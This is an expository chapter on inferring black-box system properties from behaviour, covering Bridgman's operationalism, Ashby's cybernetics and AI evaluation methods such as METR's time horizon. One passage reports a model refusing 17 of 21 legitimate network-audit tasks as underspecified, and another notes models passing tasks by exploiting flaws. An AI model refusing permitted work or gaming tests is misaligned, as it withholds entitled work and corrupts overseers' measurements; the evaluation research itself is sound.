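# Inferring the properties of black-box systems from their behaviour

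## What it means to judge a system from the outside

Black-box inference means working out what a system is like from its inputs and outputs, without looking inside it or relying on knowledge of how its makers built it. Electrical engineers do this with faulty equipment, and psychologists with rats in mazes. In recent years, people who test artificial intelligence have faced the same problem.

Suppose an engineer has a sealed device with one dial and two levers, each with ten positions. The engineer cannot open the device but has to predict what the dial's needle will do once the device is in service. In an hour of trials, the needle swings to 7 whenever both levers are at the top and otherwise stays at 0. Then the engineer puts both levers at the top once more, and the needle does not move. A counter inside may have run out, a spring may have slipped, or the device may work partly by chance.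 More trials will rule out some of these explanations, but it is harder to say whether they could ever rule out all but one.

A few terms describe the engineer's position, and they apply equally to animals, people and computer programs.

- A black box is a system that someone studies only through the inputs they give it and the outputs they observe. The device on the bench is one for as long as the casing stays shut.
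- An input is anything the tester does to the system, such as setting the left lever to 4.
- An output is anything the tester observes from it, such as the needle at 7.
- The state of a system is whatever about it at a given moment, together with later inputs, fixes its later outputs. A vending machine that already holds a coin releases a drink at the press of a button, and the same machine without the coin does not.
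- An intervention is a change the experimenter makes to one factor, to see whether behaviour changes with it. Moving the left lever while leaving the right one alone is an intervention.
- Behavioural equivalence is the relation between two systems that no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell apart. A heavy wheel that turns on a spring against the drag of a liquid, and an electrical circuit with matching values, can give the same readings for every sequence of inputs.

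Equivalence depends on what the tester chooses to observe. Anyone could tell the wheel and the circuit apart by weighing them.

A tester often needs less than full equivalence. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) writes C[S](t) for the output of a system S on test input t in a test setting C, and uses a criterion P to mark that output as a success or a failure. Two systems are equivalent for the task if P(t, C[S1](t)) = P(t, C[S2](t)) for every t. A calculator that shows four decimal places and one that shows eight could be equivalent for a school exam, even though their displays differ.

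Many current examples come from AI, because testers can copy an AI system, reset it and question it as often as they like. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word. A chatbot uses these probabilities to produce its replies one word at a time. An AI agent is usually a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser. It repeatedly takes an action and receives the result before taking the next one. Chatbots and agents are built on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted.

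Testers can easily misidentify the system they are testing. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a commercial chatbot usually contains more than a language model. Most providers place hidden instructions before the user's first message, and small changes in wording can alter a model's output considerably. A tester who finds that a chatbot is evasive has therefore learned about the product as a whole, and cannot safely attribute the evasiveness to the model.

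### Four kinds of claim

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by age or gender. Suppose the staff are hospital nurses. A tester might make any of four claims about the system, each needing different evidence: that it can produce the best possible rota, that it tends to give younger nurses the better shifts, that it will never leave a trainee alone on a ward, or that it does all this because it has the goal of cutting the wage bill.

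One clear success is nearly enough to show that a system can do something, provided the tester has ruled out luck and leaked answers. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a system may have a capability without successfully showing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls having the capability competence and successfully showing it performance. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to audit and repair small neural networks that predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. With a one-sentence general instruction, the model declined 17 of 21 tasks, saying that the question left something undefined. Liu and Yang then kept the tasks the same but added an instruction to make a defensible choice wherever the task left one open, state it and carry on. The model declined none of 24. The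 earlier refusals were therefore evidence about the instruction at least as much as about the model's ability.

A claim about what a system tends to do is a claim about frequency, so a single case is weak evidence either way. The tester needs many cases, drawn from the kind of situation that matters. Tendencies also need a different scale from abilities. In item response theory, a standard mathematical treatment of test results, the probability of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how sharply success rises with ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability always makes success more likely.

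More of a tendency may not. Consider a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is the best on average, at $15. An overcautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the long shot, which is worth $5 on average. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u mark the range within which the system is likely to succeed, and A scales the peak to 1. The researchers used prompts to push language models towards and away from four tendencies, including risk aversion, and estimated θ from the results. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendency and capability together predicted it better than either alone. This is good evidence that the two are worth measuring separately, although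 a tendency induced by a prompt may be easier to detect than one a model already has.

The measuring instruments are still rough. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies. They had a language model rate the range that each test question called for, without seeing the intended range. On a seven-level scale, the two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

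The claim that a system will never do something covers every possible input, so no ordinary run of successful tests can establish it, though one counterexample refutes it. Sifakis notes that exhaustive black-box testing is possible only for systems with no memory and a finite set of inputs. If the engineer's device had no memory, 100 trials, one for each lever setting, would settle the question. If it has memory, the order of the settings also matters, and there are 10^20 different sequences of ten settings. Testing them all at one sequence a second would take about three trillion years, and the behaviour might still first appear on the eleventh setting. To conclude from tests that a system will never do something, the tester has to assume something about the system, such as a limit on how much it can remember.

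Claims about a system's inner goal, belief or model give a cause for its behaviour, and observing more of the same behaviour does not help to test them. If a rota system gives older nurses fewer hours, it may be minimising wages or copying a pattern in past rotas. Both explanations predict the same rota in an ordinary week. The tester has to construct a week for which they predict different rotas, such as one in which the older nurses are paid less than the younger ones, and see which prediction holds.

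*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts two philosophical positions on when to attribute understanding to a system. Behaviourists do so mainly on the basis of competent behaviour, while functionalists also require the right organisation of internal states. A behaviourist and a functionalist could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system understands anything.

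### Two earlier programmes

Operationalism came out of a practical problem in physics. Percy Bridgman, at Harvard, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and the existing gauges broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), this left Bridgman with no way to know the pressures he had reached and a lasting suspicion of concepts that nobody can measure. In 1927 he proposed that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Many physicists welcomed the idea, and psychologists argued about it for decades. Philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard the full doctrine as extreme, but the habit of asking for a measurement remains.

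Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s and 1950s around the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby and others. Ashby took up the sealed box as a general problem. It had sometimes arisen with a real device, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby's method began with a time-ordered record of inputs and outputs. He wanted to know which properties of the contents an experimenter can discover and which will stay hidden however long the experiment goes on.

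Bridgman asked what test would give a word its meaning, while Ashby asked how much a set of possible tests can reveal about a black box. Answering one question does not answer the other. A tester who defines "honest" by a score on a questionnaire might have no idea what mechanism produces the score. Someone with a complete table of a machine's responses might not know which of them, if any, should count as honesty.

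### Why AI systems count as black boxes

The engineer cannot see inside the casing, but staff at an AI company can inspect every weight in their own models. Nguyen observes that neural networks are in this respect easier to study than anything in the natural sciences, since mathematics and code specify them completely. People have trouble predicting a network's behaviour because they cannot make sense of this specification. A large network combines up to trillions of weights in many layers of nonlinear functions. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes the strong claim that the only way to use a theory of such a network to predict its behaviour on certain inputs is to simulate it on exactly those inputs, which amounts to running it.

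The weights of even a very small language model can mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, re-expressed a network of 2.9 million weights as roughly 331 million direct connections between interpretable parts. The strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" to an output led to the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection was a by-product of squeezing too much into too few numbers, but its size didn't reveal that. Although the researchers had every weight, they still had to run the network and measure the connections' effects over about 537 million fragments of text to find out which ones mattered.

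Results from late 2026 show that a neural network's weights can sometimes reveal what it was trained to do, so Sifakis's 2023 claim that only black-box testing could apply to neural networks, given the state of knowledge at the time, is now too strong. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as plain numbers, and it correctly named the game as Breakout without using tools. Follow-up studies found that the ability is real but inconsistent. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which identified three of four Atari games from the weights. But when asked which language a text network had trained on, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one of the three networks had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters.

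Guesswork of this kind can be mistaken for reading the system itself. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. The model mistook a network that sorted satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animal photographs. For another network, it correctly named CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 90% confidence. Ahmed then scrambled the weights within each layer's lists of numbers, so that the network could no longer classify anything. The model still offered CIFAR-10 as its best guess, at 45%. Most of these results came from single runs, but the scrambled network is an informative control because it no longer contained a working classifier to read.

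Liu and Yang made the most direct comparison between reading a network's weights and testing its behaviour. They planted a known relationship in each of a set of networks, for example a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high, and asked GPT-6 Astra to find it. Without tools, the model succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it found the two-value relationship in only one run of three. They then gave it a calculator, which in some runs held the weights and in others only returned the network's prediction for any input the model chose. The model recovered the relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and in all 12 without them, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trained a language model specifically to read weights, also attributes the difficulty to the model's inability to carry out the long chain of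 operations that connects the numbers, rather than to a lack of access to them.

For these networks, then, the weights added nothing to what experiments had already shown. The result is limited, because the networks had at most 20 inputs and the planted relationships showed up across ordinary patients. A response to one rare combination of inputs would be much harder to find by trial. Internal evidence, meaning evidence from a system's weights, activations, code or training, has made a difference for some other properties. Kundu reports that in the study by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models had learned to flatter its users, but could once it inspected how the models distributed their attention over a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the flatterer from the weights in all six runs. But large language models have billions of weights,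 and running them remains the practical way to answer most questions about how they will behave.

### The order of the work

A tester first specifies what result would count as showing the property, because otherwise no data can bear on it. The tester then chooses which inputs to give and which outputs to observe, and keeps a record of both. From this record, the tester can try to reconstruct the system's states, a problem for which the American mathematician Edward Moore proved the basic theorems in 1956. If several explanations fit, changing one factor at a time helps to distinguish them. Only then does the tester have a sound basis for inferring goals or a world model, which is information in the system from which someone could predict the consequences of actions in its environment. The tester must still justify extending the results to untried cases and check that the test measures what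 its name suggests. If doubts remain, the tester must decide whether examining the system's internals would resolve them.

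## Defining a property by a test

An operational definition defines a property by naming a test and the result that counts as showing the property. The engineer with the sealed device might call it "responsive" if the needle reaches 7 within one second of both levers being moved to the top. Two engineers who disagree about whether it is responsive can then settle the matter with a stopwatch. They may still doubt whether responsiveness in this sense is what they wanted to know about, and much of the argument over operational definitions since the 1920s has been about this doubt.

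### Bridgman's route to the idea

In his laboratory, Bridgman had to devise a series of new pressure measures, each usable at higher pressures than the last. Relativity showed him that the same difficulty could be hidden in words physicists used every day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an unexpected teaching assignment in 1914 forced him to work through Einstein's special theory, and the confusion he found there distressed him.

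Before Einstein, physicists assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not. An observer can judge this directly if both events happen in one place, but if they happen far apart, the observer also has to allow for the time that news of each event takes to arrive. Einstein defined simultaneity by a test in which two events are simultaneous if light sent from each reaches the point midway between them at the same moment. Two observers in relative motion can both apply this test correctly and get different answers, so simultaneity depends on the observer's motion as well as on the events.

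Bridgman thought that physicists could have seen part of this without any new experiment. Nobody had specified how to judge whether distant events were simultaneous, so calling them simultaneous had no fixed meaning. Bridgman (1927), in *The logic of modern physics*, examined Newton's absolute time in the same way. Newton had described it as flowing evenly without regard to anything external, but every method of measuring time compares one process with another. Bridgman concluded that absolute time was meaningless, which is different from saying that it does not exist. He hoped that if physicists checked all their concepts this way, they would never again need someone like Einstein to correct them.

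### What "length" means

Bridgman's main example was the ordinary concept of length. To measure a house lot, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and counts the repetitions. The rod also has to be at a standard temperature and free of magnetic forces, and a full description would include its path and acceleration between one position and the next. Physicists leave out such details because experience has shown that they make no measurable difference, but Bridgman warned that some of them might matter with more accurate instruments.

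A surveyor measures a large piece of land by measuring one base line with a tape, sighting distant points from both ends and calculating the remaining distances from the angles. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that triangles made of light beams follow Euclid's geometry. The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had checked that the angles of one large triangle on the ground added up to 180 degrees, within experimental error. Nobody had checked the sides of such a triangle with a metre stick, and Bridgman thought it impractical to try.

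Astronomers cannot measure the distance to the Moon with a rod, but they can sight it from opposite ends of the Earth's diameter or time a light signal there and back. Measuring distances beyond the solar system requires longer chains of inference, and for the most remote stars Bridgman's contemporaries relied on a supposed connection between a star's brightness and its spectrum. Bridgman wrote that saying a star is 100,000 light years away is "actually and conceptually an entire different kind of thing" from saying a goalpost is 100 metres away.

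Bridgman concluded that the rod and the light beam, being different operations, define different concepts and strictly ought to have different names. Surveyors call both "length" because the two methods give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both can be used. Bridgman accepted this only as a practical justification for keeping the name. The agreement does not guarantee what the methods would show outside the range where they overlap, and better instruments might reveal a difference within it.

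He found a circular argument at very small scales. Physicists had calculated the diameter of an electron by solving the equations of electrodynamics, assuming that the equations still held at that scale. They could not test this assumption because they had no way to measure lengths that small without using the equations. Any tester can fall into the same circular reasoning by using a theory of a system to calculate the score that is supposed to confirm the theory.

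### Operational definitions in psychology

Many psychologists of the time relied on introspection, in which people report on their own experience and nobody else can check what they say. Behaviourists wanted to replace it with a method whose results others could check, and Bridgman's book seemed to offer one. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring apparently coined the word "operationism" for Bridgman's method. Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens, who studied how people perceive tones, became its most aggressive promoter. Stevens held that, for scientific purposes, to experience something is to react to it discriminately. On this view, a listener hears two tones as different if the listener reliably responds to them differently.

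Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, needed to control how hungry his rats were while they solved problems, so he defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. A rat that had gone a day without food therefore counted as hungrier than one that had gone six hours, regardless of what either felt. This gave Tolman a measure related to hunger that he could set with a clock, though he did not deny that hunger is a feeling. An obvious weakness of the definition is that a sick rat may have no appetite after a day without food.

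Bridgman disliked what the psychologists had made of his work, and at a symposium in 1953 he said that he had created a Frankenstein. By 1936 he was writing privately of Stevens, "I have rather washed my hands of him". His dispute with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, over who has to perform an operation, was longer and more severe. The behaviourists valued operations because anyone could observe and repeat them. Bridgman insisted that the checking and judging in science were "as private as my toothache", and he would not treat a report of another person's measurement as equivalent to his own measurement.

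Part of the quarrel came from a selective reading of Bridgman's book. Koch (1993) accused psychologists of relying on a single slogan taken out of its paragraph, that a concept is synonymous with a set of operations. The charge has some substance, because Bridgman allowed in the next sentence that the operations behind a mental concept are themselves mental. Skinner also objected to the slogan, writing in *Cumulative Record* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) that it "cannot be taken literally" and that nobody had found an equally explicit replacement.

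Testers have rightly followed the behaviourists in favouring public procedures over private ones. A buyer who reads that an AI system scored 80% on a test did not run the test, so the figure is useful only if the procedure is public enough for someone else to repeat.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if a test supplies the whole meaning of a word, nobody can ask whether the test is a good one. If hunger is defined as the time since the last feeding, a sick rat that refuses to eat long after its last feeding is hungry by definition, and its refusal is no evidence that the test is wrong. Similarly, if a company defined an "honest" chatbot as one that scores 90% on a certain questionnaire, a chatbot that had memorised the answers would count as honest.

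This defeats the slogan, and Bridgman had already given it up. In 1938 he admitted that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and he suggested that to know what a term means is to know the conditions under which one would use it. A measurement is only one of those conditions. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that the more sophisticated psychologists never needed the slogan. In her reading, they used an operational definition to specify, partially and provisionally, which observations they would treat as signs of what they were studying. They could revise the definition when those observations proved misleading. "Hunger" then means more than the clock reading, so it makes sense to ask whether the clock measures hunger. Psychologists call this the question of construct validity.

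Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected that Bridgman's rule would create a new concept for every measuring instrument. A mercury thermometer and an electrical one would measure different properties. Physics would lose its general laws, since a law about temperature would become a separate law for each instrument. Hempel thought scientists should instead adjust their measuring procedures as their theories improve, to keep the whole system simple.

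Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name where results agree, but that only partly answers the objection. His 1927 book contains a better reply, which his critics often overlooked. He distinguished concepts that scientists can reach by only one route from concepts that they can reach by several physically different ones. For example, nobody can see the stress inside a solid beam, but different kinds of experiment provide evidence about it. Bridgman suggested that when people call such a hidden thing real, they mean that there are several independent routes to it. If so, agreement between different tests is evidence of something beyond the tests themselves.

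In 1956 the American psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen developed a version of this idea that they called converging operations, meaning two or more experimental procedures that together eliminate rival explanations of a result. In one of their examples, people saw words flashed briefly on a screen and needed a longer exposure to report a vulgar word than a neutral one. They might have been slower to perceive vulgar words, or they might have perceived them just as quickly but hesitated to say them aloud. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by asking people to say a neutral word when they see a vulgar one, and a vulgar word when they see a neutral one. The cause is in perception if people still need longer when the word on the screen is vulgar, and in the response if they need longer when the word they have to say is vulgar.

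Converging operations must differ in ways that help distinguish between the competing explanations. Repeating the original experiment a hundred times or using a different set of vulgar words would not separate perception from embarrassment. An experimenter who doubts Tolman's measure of hunger, the hours since a rat last ate, could measure how much the rat eats and how hard it will work for food. These measures would usually rise together as the hours pass, but in the sick rat they would not rise with the time since it last ate.

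The Yale physicist Henry Margenau objected to the word "operation" itself. If it covers only work with laboratory instruments, the rule excludes much good physics, including the quantum wavefunction, which Bridgman accepted even though it connects with instruments only indirectly. If the word also covers calculation and thought, almost any concept has operations behind it and the rule excludes almost nothing. Psychologists faced the same choice, because their experiments depended on spoken instructions and reports, and it was hard to explain why those were more trustworthy than introspection.

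Bridgman conceded in 1953 that he had never analysed what makes an operation suitable. Operationalism therefore fails as a general theory of meaning, but a tester can manage with the more modest requirement that other people can follow and repeat the procedure, including its calculations. Nearly all modern measurements of AI systems include such calculations.

### METR's time horizon

One of the most widely quoted of these measurements is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research non-profit. It is the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It does not depend on how long the agent itself takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

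METR first collects tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has to be self-contained and suitable for automatic scoring. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. The January 2026 version of the collection contained 228 tasks.

Next, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. The professionals generally receive the same instructions and resources as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. Some tasks lack reliable human times, so their lengths are based on an expert's figure instead.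 This applies to 29% of the task lengths, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

METR then equips the model with a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks. They run the model six times on each task in the main set, limiting the time and the amount of text it can process. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the task, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

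The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the length of a task in human time, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are the values that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the probability is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the corresponding 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

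If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of succeeding at half-hour tasks and a 20% chance at eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes. Two models with the same horizon can therefore differ greatly in how far someone could rely on them. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

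A system with an even chance of success on two-hour tasks can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon it first put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Repeated runs of one system on one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so expected if human time were all that mattered. Whether a given system can do a task therefore depends on something besides the task's length.

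The figures have risen quickly. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes the January revision of the task collection, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart some eight months later, has one of 5 hours 20 minutes. Among models released since 2023, horizons were doubling about every 131 days, or growing nearly sevenfold a year. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in November 2026. It added tasks estimated to take people far longer, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

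The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might bias the growth rate.

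The definition also covers only work that a program can score. Newsroom America summarises the results of METR's November update, which included some tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, although METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

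### When the tasks run out

METR's problem with its tasks closely resembles Bridgman's problem with his gauges. Most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there are few failures to fit the curve to, and a much stronger model would get almost the same results. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

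*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on every task, would require more than 3,200 hours of human time and cost more than a million dollars. Fifty tasks ten times as long would require more than 32,000 hours. It is tempting to estimate the times instead. In the January revision, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

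The English potter Josiah Wedgwood met a similar difficulty in the eighteenth century. His kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass, so no existing thermometer would work in them. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at great heat and built a new scale on the assumption that it shrinks in proportion to temperature. The scale began at red heat, which is above the boiling point of mercury, so it did not overlap with the range of ordinary thermometers. He used the expansion of silver to connect the two, and calculated a temperature of 21,877°F for one of his furnaces.

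The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell that the readings on Wedgwood's scale were wrong, even though he had no better thermometer. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and the extra fuel and stronger draught could not account for the enormous gap between these two points on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to show that practical operations that involve no measurement, such as stoking a fire and watching a metal melt, can still expose a bad measurement.

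Unlike Wedgwood, METR had an overlap between its old and new tests, because it tested 14 models again when it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the new horizons fell within the uncertainty of the old ones, which by Bridgman's standard justified keeping the name. But the agreement was loose. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

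The software around the model also counts as part of the operation. METR changed its testing software in the same revision and ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and one other model did better with the old software by more than chance would explain.

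Equal increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. They see no reason to assume that this pattern will continue for tasks longer than those now available. Bridgman had warned of the same problem when he wrote that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", meaning that we can always state a higher number, even after the measurement behind it has stopped working.

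Different ways of measuring can also produce very different figures under the same name. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on real work in their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability, so the rough size of the gap matters more than the exact ratios. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work in someone's job.

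The companies and METR have measured different quantities, which is a more exact conclusion than Naam's that the charts are wrong. METR's figure can be correct for self-contained tasks with automatic scoring and still be badly wrong as a forecast of what a model will do in an office. Each horizon should be labelled with the tasks it came from.

### What to write down

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its rota system favours younger nurses, and wants a definition that a second tester could apply without consulting the first. The definition would have to state the following.

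- The system, including the version of the model, any hidden instructions from the provider, and the tools and scaffold around it. If the provider changes the hidden instructions in March, a result from February describes a different system.
- The conditions of the test, such as the wording of the request, the time allowed, the number of attempts, and whether the system can remember earlier rotas. In Liu and Yang's experiment, one added instruction was enough to end a model's refusals.
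- The procedure, in enough detail to repeat. The tester might invent 200 wards in which age has no connection with skill, seniority or the shifts that nurses request, and ask for one four-week rota for each.
- The scoring rule, including the result that counts as showing the property. The system might count as favouring younger nurses if those under 35 get at least 10% more free weekends than the rest, averaged over all the wards. The rule also has to cover awkward cases, such as a rota that leaves a shift empty, and the tester should settle them before seeing any results.
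- The range of application. If the invented wards had between 10 and 40 nurses, the result covers wards of that size. To apply the same word to a hospital of 2,000 staff, the tester needs a new procedure, and should first run both procedures on some wards that either can handle, to see whether they agree.

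## Choosing inputs and outputs and recording behaviour

A tester who has a definition must still decide what inputs to give the system, what to record of its response and how to organise the record. The founders of cybernetics treated these as questions to be answered the same way for a machine, an animal or a person.

### Classifying systems by what they do

*Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) reports that an anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach the right height during the Second World War. By then a fighter plane had moved on, so Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast the plane's position from tracking data. A short, influential essay grew out of this work, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

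In that essay, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study an object through its output and the relation of that output to its input. They contrasted this with "functional" study, which examines how the object is organised inside. A torpedo and a cat have little in common structurally, but an observer can ask the same questions about the behaviour of both:

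- Does the object supply the energy for what it does? A thrown stone does not, so its behaviour is passive.
- Is the behaviour directed at some final condition? A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A target-seeking torpedo has one.
- Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way? They do for the torpedo. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes would probably reach its muscles too late.
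- Does the object act on a forecast? An amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

In negative feedback, signals from the goal correct an object's behaviour according to how far the object is from the goal. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, turns back, overshoots further and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum controls feedback in voluntary movement. To reach this idea, they had to know where the patients' disease was as well as how the patients behaved.

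In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving. He also imagined a ship towing a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The rope would correct any swerve and the torpedo would eventually hit the ship, so it seemed to qualify as purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. By Malapi-Nelson's account, they dismissed some of Taylor's points as merely verbal, and their best argument was that he relied on a Newtonian picture of causes that did not suit complex systems.

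The 1943 essay contains a more direct answer. The ship supplies the energy that moves the towed torpedo, so the torpedo's behaviour is passive and the question of purpose does not arise. But Taylor could have given the torpedo its own motor and used the rope only for steering, and nothing in the classification seems to exclude that case. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. The concept of feedback has lasted better, since an experimenter can test for it by moving the target and seeing whether the path changes. Wiener described the essay as only a programme for experiments, and it gives no instructions for conducting them.

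### From a record to a table

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) explained how to study a black box by asking the reader to imagine one that has just fallen from a flying saucer, about which nobody can assume anything. The experimenter begins by choosing inputs and outputs. Any real object offers an unlimited number of both, since the experimenter could prod it, shine a light on it, photograph it or take its temperature. The choice may be arbitrary and provisional, but the experimenter must make one to work in an orderly way. Ashby compared the experimenter to a ship's engineer, who acts on the engines through a row of levers and sees the results on a row of dials.

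The experimenter then keeps a protocol, Ashby's word for the time-ordered record of input and output states. In his example, the box hums steadily at 11.18 while the experimenter does nothing. At 11.19 the experimenter pushes a switch and the note rises. At 11.20 the experimenter pushes a button by accident, and the box heats up by 20°C. The experimenter records the accident too. An experimenter who knows nothing about the box needs no skill to choose the inputs, because throwing dice is as defensible as any other method. Someone who has met similar boxes may be able to choose more efficiently.

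Suppose a box has one switch, which can be up or down, and one lamp, which can be red, green or blue. Every second, an experimenter tosses a coin to set the switch and writes down the following.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | up | up | down | up | down | up | down | down | up | up | down | down |
| Lamp | red | green | blue | blue | red | red | green | red | red | green | blue | blue |

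The experimenter sorts the protocol by listing the colours that came next after each combination of switch position and lamp colour. For example, the switch was up and the lamp was red at seconds 1, 6 and 9, and green followed each time.

| Switch | What followed red | What followed green | What followed blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | green, green, green | blue, blue | red |
| Down | red, red | red | blue, blue |

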